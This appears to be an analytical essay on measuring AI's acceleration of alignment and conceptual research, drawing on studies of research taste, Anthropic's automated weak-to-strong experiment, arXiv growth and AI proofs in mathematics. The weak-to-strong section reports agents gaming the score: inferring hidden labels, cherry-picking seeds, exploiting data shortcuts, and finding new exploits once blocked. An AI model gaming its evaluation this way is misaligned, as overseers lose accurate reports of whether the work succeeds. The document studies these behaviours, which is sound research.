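OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced between January and August 2026. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction, while technical help and run monitoring grew noticeably. This suggests that researchers rarely hand planning to agents, but the share of text is a weak measure of how much agents influence plans. An agent might write 20,000 tokens of code for an experiment and 20 tokens advising against the next one. The advice would be 0.1 percent of the text, even if it saved a month of work.

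Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes by originality. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published components in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one contains a component that isn't in the literature. Most submissions from the stronger runs were composed. Modified ones were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 submissions was classed as invented, nor was any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs.

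The human experts also invented nothing. Of their submissions, 20 percent were classed as tuned, 72 percent as composed and 8 percent as modified. Perhaps a 40-hour task with a clear score rewards combining known methods, and few people would risk the time on anything more unusual. The result therefore can't show that people have an ability that models lack. A model can outperform experts on this benchmark without inventing anything, so its score is poor evidence that it could find a new definition or explanation.

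### Whether ideas, selection or testing is scarce

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. If AI makes ideas easy to generate, those tasks may include choosing which ideas to test and testing them, and a lab's backlog of untested hypotheses may grow.

A lab's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even as its research speeds up. A lab that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog each month. If it starts thinking of 30 and testing 16, it adds 14 a month, even though it tests twice as many as before. The size of the backlog is also a poor measure of the hypotheses' quality, since most of the 14 may not be worth testing.

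How much extra ideas help depends on how well researchers select among them. Suppose that 5 in every 100 ideas are good and that a lab can test only 25. It compares the ideas in pairs on paper, keeps the one it prefers from each pair, and repeats this until 25 are left. If it recognizes a good idea next to a bad one with probability p, two rounds reduce 100 ideas to 25, of which about 5 × p² are good. (This ignores the rare cases in which two good ideas meet.) Starting with 200 ideas takes three rounds and leaves about 10 × p³. With coin tosses, Fable 5's 60 percent and the researchers' 77 percent as values of p, the results are:

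| Accuracy of each comparison | Good ideas among the 25 tested, starting with 100 | Starting with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 77% | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Doubling the number of ideas multiplies the number of good ones tested by 2p, where p is the lab's accuracy at selecting ideas. The extra ideas add nothing if the lab selects no better than chance, and at 60 percent accuracy they increase the number of good ideas tested by a fifth. Raising the accuracy from 60 to 77 percent helps much more. It brings the number of good ideas tested to about 3.0, as would doubling the number of tests from 25 to 50. For a lab in this position, selection and testing are scarcer than ideas.

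This conclusion depends on the extra ideas being as good as the original ones and on the list containing what the lab needs. The team that mistook accuracy for honesty could not have added the missing distinction to its list by selecting or testing ideas, however much it did of either. In the honesty project, agents proposed the 163 methods, while people defined deception. Anthropic's agents likewise proposed their own hypotheses about how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

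### Interpreting results

Interpreting results well means separating real effects from luck and picking out the finding that matters. Luck becomes a bigger problem when experiments are easy to run, because teams try more methods. Suppose a team tests equally good methods whose scores vary between runs by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten methods will look about 3 points better than average, and the best of 163 will look more than 5 points better. A team that doesn't know how much its scores vary could mistake either gap for progress.

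In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts guarded against this mistake. In their first experiment they measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and they later disregarded any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. It also put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea partway through, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

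Fable 5.1 nevertheless scored at least roughly as well as the experts, possibly because TasteVal's scoring has little noise by design, so a model that skips repeated runs doesn't lose much. In a safety project, where scores can depend on how a few lines of code classify an ambiguous reply, skipping repeated runs could lead a team to adopt a method that doesn't work.

More training runs don't necessarily help. Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 write and run its own code instead of working through the Coder. It did about three times as many training runs, but its multiplier was about the same (0.80, compared with 0.84 with the Coder), and it was slightly more likely to chase improvements that were only noise.

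Analysis appears to be one of the better areas for OpenAI's agents. TechRadar reports that between August and October 2026, they had an estimated success rate of 58 percent on analysis tasks, compared with 43 percent on building research infrastructure. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may keep the hardest interpretations for themselves. Agents can also complete an analysis without reaching a sound conclusion. Those in the Princeton study finished their analyses but dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data.

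### Is judgment one more skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The improvement on the next-step test fits this view, and the TasteVal results fit it better because the scores came from experiments that were actually run. Between 2023 and 2026, models went from needing far more computing time than an expert to needing less than half as much.

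The opposing view is that these tests cover only the part of judgment that someone can score, and that models have improved mainly at that part. Companies can train models on tasks with a clear score, but nobody has a quick way to tell a model that it chose an unimportant problem. The gap is clearest in Claude Opus 5, which was roughly level with the experts on TasteVal but close to guessing when choosing between safety proposals. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested on that task scored within two standard deviations of chance.

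The experiment in which Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score gives each view some support. Both models did worse without the score, as expected if they depended on it. But the newer model's performance fell by no greater a proportion than the older one's, and it built better tests of its own. Judgment that doesn't rely on a given score may therefore be improving at a similar rate from a lower level. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and four tasks, and those tasks still had a hidden score, whereas conceptual research may have no score at all.

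The evidence favors Anthropic's view on choosing experiments for a problem that someone has already defined, but it is too limited to show a trend in either direction on choosing the problem itself. Ninety-two pairs of proposals are too few to detect a modest improvement from one model to the next, and the labels record what researchers preferred, not which projects succeeded. A larger set, with some of the proposals carried out, would be a much better test.

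Anthropic also argues that the choice of problem may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This may be true of capabilities research, where the measure of success changes slowly. The argument is less convincing for safety research, where much of the work can be finding out what to measure.

Forecasts of AI progress already depend on how fast research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn converted their 3-month trend into points on Epoch's index and put it into the AI Futures Project's model, which multiplies the number of experiments by taste. This raised the estimated probability that improvements in taste alone would make AI research speed up at an increasing rate from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. Among other things, it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast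 as skill at choosing experiments.

They also added taste to the model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. With taste included, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

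## An alignment problem handed to agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a rare direct comparison of people and AI on a safety problem. The problem, an open one in alignment, is how to train a strong AI model when the only available supervisor is weaker. Two Anthropic researchers spent a week on it before AI agents worked on it, choosing every experiment themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents scored far higher than the researchers.

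### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems to do work that people can't reliably judge. To study this situation now, researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. The small model, or weak teacher, labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. The researchers then train the larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They want to know whether the student can draw on its earlier training to answer correctly where the teacher was wrong.

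The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent right, and the student would get 80 percent right if it trained on correct labels. If the student gets 65 percent right after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, and a negative PGR means that it did worse than its teacher. The formula resembles the one in the honesty project, but its upper limit is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, not a perfect score.

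In Anthropic's study, the student had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. Each training run took less than two hours.

### Two researchers and nine agents

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Wen and colleagues then launched nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, code for training models and the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and could copy each other's code. They had no access to the correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

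After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. They had worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, the student's accuracy would have risen from 64.6 to 79.4 percent.

These figures don't give a speedup, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost about $16,800, almost as much as the agents cost. The agents achieved much more at a similar cost, but they started with the researchers' work, and the five days don't include the effort of building the datasets.

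### One method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75. It tries to find the teacher's more reliable labels without knowing any correct ones. A language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The method takes these lists from the student before training and checks four things about each example:

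- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts the teacher's label from the list
- whether the most similar examples have the same label
- whether there are many similar examples
- whether the teacher was moderately unsure, since great confidence may come from a shortcut and great doubt from a guess

It combines the results into one score, keeps the best half of the examples and trains the student only on those.

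A simplified version of the second check shows why this can work. Suppose the teacher labels 70 percent of examples correctly, its mistakes fall at random, and each example has the same correct label as its five nearest neighbors. About 63 percent of the labels will match the majority of their neighbors' labels, and about 92 percent of those will be correct. Real mistakes are less random. A teacher that always prefers longer replies will mislabel whole groups of similar examples, and the check will miss those mistakes.

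Wen and colleagues call Overlap Density "alien", although they found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and verify than to think of. The parts of Overlap Density are fairly familiar, so Jaffe and Sherburn would probably class it as a new combination of published components.

### Uneven transfer and attempts to game the score

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on math and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

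A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the method tested was the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one.

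The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually correct. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the best result, or inferred hidden labels from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

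Some of these tricks would have passed an ordinary check, because the shortcuts in the math and coding data also worked on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test whether methods generalized. Even without cheating, the agents could request scores as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions and probably includes some luck. The agents had developed the method on other data, so its 0.94 on math is good evidence that luck explains only a small part of the 0.97.

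### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the main follow-up, which includes the honesty project. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, also worked on nine other failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Their score combined several benchmarks and was harder to game than the single PGR in April, and they submitted trained models without seeing the test questions.

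As with deception, the top method for each of the other failures improved the model's score on a hidden benchmark. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. They don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. This comparison is a weaker measure of speed than the one in April, when the researchers could run experiments.

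In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that after 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit made of simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

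None of this shows that agents are equally good at safety research in general. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI has observed that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks.

### What people supplied

The April experiment automated parts of every phase of a research project, but people did some of the work in each one.

| Phase | People | Agents |
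|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chose the problem and the two models | Chose which idea to try next |
| Design | Chose PGR as the score; built three datasets; wrote the starting directions | Thought up training methods and quick tests of them |
| Build | Wrote helper code and tuned the earlier methods | Wrote the code for new methods |
| Run | Set up the scoring server | Trained and tested the students |
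| Analyze | Disqualified cheating; tested transfer | Worked out which parts of a method helped |
| Communicate | Wrote the report | Posted findings for the other agents |

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 454* that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played. The table suggests that he underrated the score and the datasets that people supplied, without which the agents would have had nothing to optimize.

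The directions were short and vague. One agent started from the idea of combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without using labels). Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without directions. These agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly, but they still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

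To measure variety, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. It collapsed quickly in the team without directions, but distinct starting points prevented this. More detailed guidance didn't help. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

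The comparison included only one team of each kind. Because the agents in a team read each other's findings, a lucky early discovery could have helped all nine, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

### Do varied directions help elsewhere?

Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a smaller benefit on a problem outside alignment. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents tried to train the best language model they could within strict limits on size and time. Some worked alone, some in a team of ten with the same instructions, and some in a team of ten with different specialties that people had chosen.

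| Team | Trials per hour | Improvement after 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.3 | 0.52% |
| Ten identical agents | 16.8 | 0.60% |
| Ten specialists | 18.2 | 0.73% |

Ten identical agents ran trials more than seven times as fast as one agent but made only slightly more progress per trial. The specialists ran trials just 8 percent faster than the identical agents, so Ning and colleagues attribute the specialists' lead mainly to more varied proposals and better division of the work. When the specialists continued to 900 trials, their improvement rose only to 0.81 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) offers a possible reason variety helps. It mapped research agents' submissions by similarity and found that each run tended to stay in one region, or "idea basin".

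Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in their August follow-up. The 30 runs they started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas declined slightly while scores kept rising.

The two Anthropic studies may be compatible. For many of the ten failures, published research contained a good method to build on, and 98 percent of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Variety probably matters more on a problem like weak-to-strong supervision, where earlier methods had achieved little. The August agents also ran on a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, which is a source of human ideas. The researchers' proposals were specific, so they resembled the list of ready-made ideas that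 had hurt performance in April more than the vague directions that had helped.

### What kind of progress the score measured

The agents came up with methods different from the two researchers' four, tested them and used the results to decide what to try next. Faster coding alone would have let the researchers tune their own methods sooner. The agents also succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. This is a modest kind of conceptual progress, since it gives researchers a reason to reconsider those directions.

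But people had defined progress in advance by choosing the score. The agents did not have to assess whether a small model judging chatbot replies is a good substitute for a person supervising a much more capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues treat the experiment as an example of early automation, in which people set the targets. They also sketch a later stage in which agents would invent new research paradigms and metrics. As examples, they give the ones used in this experiment, weak-to-strong generalization and PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023.

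The experiment also differs from the problem it represents, because computing PGR requires correct labels that people supervising a more capable AI wouldn't have. The student learned only from a weak teacher, but the agents could see which methods worked from a score based on the correct labels. The transfer to math suggests that a method can be useful beyond the data agents used to find it, but it doesn't show that they could have found it without the score.

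Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Whether it does depends on how long experiments take. If each agent ran one two-hour experiment at a time, 800 total hours would allow about 400 experiments, or 44 per agent. If each experiment took a week, the same search would take 44 weeks, and choosing experiments well would matter much more. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to require slow experiments like these, because the failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time.

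### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In its summary, Anthropic says only that the bottleneck could move there. The claim is convincing for problems whose outcomes can be graded. The agents could propose and test methods cheaply, but Wen and colleagues repeatedly had to fix the scoring and still had to check the results on new data.

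For alignment research as a whole, the claim may be too narrow. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued shortly before the experiment that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Designing an evaluation involves some of this work, but an evaluation that no agent can cheat can still measure something unimportant. Africa thinks AI can help suggest precise versions of a concern, but doesn't expect that within 18 months it will replace human judgment about whether those versions capture the concern. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude has passed the Anthropic alignment team's interview on research brainstorming since Sonnet 3.7, but it too warns that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste could become the bottleneck.

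Agents might also take over the design of evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested this by asking an agent to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent could revise each benchmark ten times, using comments from an AI reviewer and the scores of models that attempted the tasks. Without human direction, it produced a benchmark so easy that it could hardly distinguish between strong models. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100.

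Human direction made the benchmarks harder, especially when it was detailed. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83 when people had described the aim in one sentence and 66 when they had written a detailed plan and selected the source material. On another, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 91 and 84. The model that created the first benchmark scored 43.5 on the version with detailed direction, much lower than Opus 5, so some of the added difficulty may have been specific to that model.

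The unaided agent also chose its own topic, and Li and colleagues ran it only once, so its score of 98 isn't a clean baseline. They used the same model to create the benchmarks and judge their validity, which makes the quality check less independent. Their results suggest that people still add something to evaluation design, though Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve. They didn't test whether agents can design an evaluation for alignment, where a difficult benchmark is of little use unless it measures the behavior that matters.

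## Conceptual alignment research and what programming studies can say about it

The agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision had a score to raise, and the developers in the programming studies had tasks to finish. A researcher trying to define what it means for a model to have a goal has neither. Before anyone can say how much AI speeds up this kind of work, they need a way to judge how far the work has progressed.

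### Papers, ratings and predictions

Papers are the easiest research output to count. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Kat Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up some parts of research.

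The number of papers can double without any gain in understanding. According to the Russian-language news site The Insider, arXiv's volunteer moderators are seeing more papers that are narrow and have little content, and more single studies split into several papers. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers. Since October 1, arXiv has allowed each submitter at most two papers a month, so later counts will partly reflect this limit.

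Prachee Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, argues that someone working with agents can now get from one question to the next in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions. Both descriptions probably fit some of the extra 20,000 papers, but the total doesn't show how many fit each. In conceptual work, progress can even lower the paper count. If someone shows that two groups have been studying the same problem under different names, the field may need fewer papers afterward.

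Experts could instead rate the work, but they disagree so often that a study would need a great deal of it. Suppose researchers write memos on conceptual questions, half of them with AI, and the AI-assisted memo really is better in 70 percent of matched pairs. With a judge who never makes a mistake, a study needs about 47 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If real judges pick the better memo with probability q and make their mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability

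q² + (1 − q)²

The safety researchers who judged proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed 53 percent of the time before discussion, which corresponds to a q of about 0.62. A judge of that quality would prefer the AI-assisted memo in only 55 percent of pairs (0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38), so the study would need about 800 pairs. After discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time on strongly held preferences, which corresponds to a q of 0.8 and reduces the number of pairs needed to about 130. That estimate is optimistic, because judges who have talked to each other are more likely to share a mistake. Judges also reward good writing, and a model can make a weak argument read well.

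Changes in research agendas are a closer measure of conceptual progress, since better ideas should alter what people do next. A study could record which projects several teams plan, show them the new work, and see which plans change. But a mistaken idea can redirect a field as much as a good one. Agendas also change because of funding, new models, or events such as OpenAI's security incident in July. And an idea may take years to have an effect.

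Researchers could also measure conceptual progress by listing a field's confusions, such as whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it is playing, and counting how many have been resolved. The count would leave out confusions that nobody had noticed, and these can matter most, as they did for the team that mistook accuracy for honesty. It might also wrongly include confusions that people stopped discussing because they lost interest, since from outside these look much like resolved ones.

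Predictions that later come true are the hardest of these measures to fake, but they can take a long time to confirm. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a model with aims of its own. In a note to the essay, Carlsmith cites a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues got a model to behave somewhat like a schemer, a model that works against its developers to gain power. The experiment came five years after the analysis, and Carlsmith still considers its result open to debate because the model's goals were fairly benign and the situation was artificial. Definitions may not lead to any predictions until someone builds a test around them.

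### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

Better checking would not remove the difficulty. Mathematicians can verify a proof to almost everyone's satisfaction but still disagree about how much AI's proofs have advanced their subject. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of agents running in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

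Three days later, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of new insight because it usually took a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. If a model can find a solution without anyone going through this process, the number of solved problems may rise much faster than mathematicians' understanding.

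Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that OpenAI's proof ran to 166 pages and contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that being dropped on the summit of Everest from the air is very different from climbing it.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its attitude is wrong. But he agrees that people learn from attempting a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by working out the differences between successive cubes. He never got a proof, but he found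 a pattern in repeated differences that later helped him understand polynomials much better.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medalists' objections to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, for example when some proofs grew too long for any one person to absorb. A whole community may have to work out what an AI's proof means, as communities have done with human proofs. If he is right, a useful measure of progress would be how long it takes before people who had no part in a proof can use its ideas.

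Someone also has to state a question before a proof can settle it. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true and straightforward to prove from the moment he conceived it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Conceptual alignment research involves a lot of this work and has few agreed statements to prove. Because it has a practical purpose, its arguments also need to be understood. An argument that a model is safe is of little use to a developer who can't tell whether its assumptions hold for that model, whereas a theorem is true even if nobody understands its proof.

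### Whether discoveries are arriving faster

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush asked whether AI had raised the overall rate of discovery. They collected public records of discoveries and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. The table shows some of those records. Vulnerabilities are software flaws that an attacker might exploit.

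| Record | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| Combinatorics papers on arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year | 2, and half of a third |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

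METR concludes that vulnerability discovery has accelerated sharply and that mathematics has probably accelerated somewhat. Even for vulnerabilities, the size of the gain depends on which ones are counted. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited was only 10 percent higher. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months after its disclosure, so the gap may narrow. In cURL, a program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

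METR rejects paper counts as a measure of mathematical discovery and instead uses lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve them. In 2026, AI had helped solve three of the listed problems by August, which METR calls weak evidence of acceleration. (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came later.) A longer list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, shows a clearer rise, but METR has no good explanation for the part of that rise that dates from 2024.

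The third result is the most surprising. METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency over time, even though agents are best suited to problems like these, whose outcomes can be graded. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms, that some fields may be harder for language models, and that companies may keep their efficiency gains secret. Secrecy would fit METR's later finding that Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before.

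METR notes that most scientists' work can't be judged by a single number, and that when it can, this is generally because the results are easy to check. To look for a change in the rate of conceptual alignment progress, someone would first need a dated list of problems and agreement on which ones people had solved.

Several companies have also reported discoveries that needed no expert prompting. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR points out that expertise may still have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the solution. Mathematicians had also stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and agreed on its importance long before anyone gave it to an AI, while conceptual alignment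 researchers often have to work out for themselves what the question is and whether it matters.

### Hidden assumptions in experimental science

Laboratory work needs conceptual progress too, and readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed with him about how much this matters. One critic, giving an example from biology, had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The critic thought the shorter figure was actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that the researchers who reported it had assumed, without noticing, that reabsorption cleared the gap. Repeating either experiment would give the same result, so someone who trusted only tests might conclude that the answer depends on the method and never find the mistake.

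The critic concludes that feedback from experiments and proofs won't produce an AI that is good at ordinary science unless training on it also happens to produce conceptual skill. Carlsmith agrees that ordinary science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but he classifies claims by how people can evaluate them. If an AI suggested that the chemical drifts away before cells absorb it, someone could probably test the suggestion, so he would count it as empirical.

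This answer covers the mistakes that an AI points out, but not the ones it misses. Suppose an AI reviews 100 papers, 20 of which rest on a hidden false assumption, and it flags 10 of those 20 and no others. Researchers who check the 10 will find that the AI was right every time. Unless they also examine the other 90 papers, they won't learn that it missed half the mistakes. Carlsmith replied that other fields have a similar problem. Researchers can test a new model design that an AI proposes, but they can't easily tell what better designs it failed to propose. Leaving aside AI systems that withhold ideas on purpose, he sees no clear reason why this problem should slow alignment research more than other research.

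A second critic thought Carlsmith's categories were a distraction and that only the ease of verifying progress matters. On this view, some scientists work out the right answer early from hints and indirect evidence, then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers cannot settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can hire others who agree. Carlsmith accepts that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but defends his categories as an account of what makes verification easy.

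The biology example matters more for the speed of research than the choice of categories does. More measurements would not have resolved the conflict until someone questioned what the first method measured. After that, a single experiment might have been enough. A missing idea can therefore hold up a project even when every claim in it is testable. Fast experiments become valuable once someone has the idea, because they shorten the argument about whether it is right. Conceptual alignment research needs the same kind of idea, but can't use experiments to settle whether it is right.

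How good AI is at supplying such thoughts is a separate question. In 2025, Carlsmith considered the leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and found them helpful in thinking through conceptual questions. The first critic complained that models sometimes praised an idea without mentioning a serious confusion in it. Both were describing their own experience with models that are now well out of date. Both could be right, since a model can argue well about a problem that someone has pointed out and still fail to notice problems on its own.

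### What carries over from programming

The programming studies timed work that someone had already chosen and that had a recognizable end. A speedup is meaningless without both conditions, and conceptual research often lacks both. A researcher may spend three months on what it means to have a goal, then conclude that they should have asked a different question. That could be progress, even though the original task is unfinished. A second researcher, working with AI, might arrive at yet another question, leaving no common task to time.

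The studies do apply to the code in a conceptual project. But if coding takes a tenth of the time, as in the earlier example, even instant coding would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.11, and the studies don't directly measure the other nine tenths. A model that has become much better at programming may well have become better at reasoning in general, but this needs its own test. Two of the strongest agents scored close to chance when Baig and colleagues had them choose between safety proposals.

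Some of these studies' lessons about measurement probably carry over to conceptual research. People misjudge their own speed, and METR (2026) repeated in February that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable. Conceptual researchers get even less feedback than programmers, who eventually see how many hours a task took. A philosopher may never find out that a week of fluent discussion with a model led nowhere. Researchers could also underestimate a model's help, for example by later remembering its good objection as their own.

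Activity also tends to grow faster than outcomes, as lines of code grew faster than software releases. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The figures for vulnerabilities show a similar gap. The size of the gap in software doesn't carry over to conceptual research, though, because an argument about what a goal is doesn't pass through a series of countable products, as code does on its way to a release.

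Review is likely to be a bigger bottleneck for conceptual research than for software. Suppose five researchers each write one long argument a month and spend two days thinking through each of the other four. Reading then takes 8 of each researcher's 20 working days. If AI lets each of them write three arguments a month, reading would take 24 days, more than they have. They would have to skim, ignore some of the arguments or let AI review them. The software company that He and colleagues studied also reduced human review, but automatic tests could catch some of the faults that reviewers missed. Nothing similar catches subtle mistakes in a philosophical argument. Something like this is already happening at arXiv, where submissions in September 2026 produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators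 have.

### Whether cheaper experiments help

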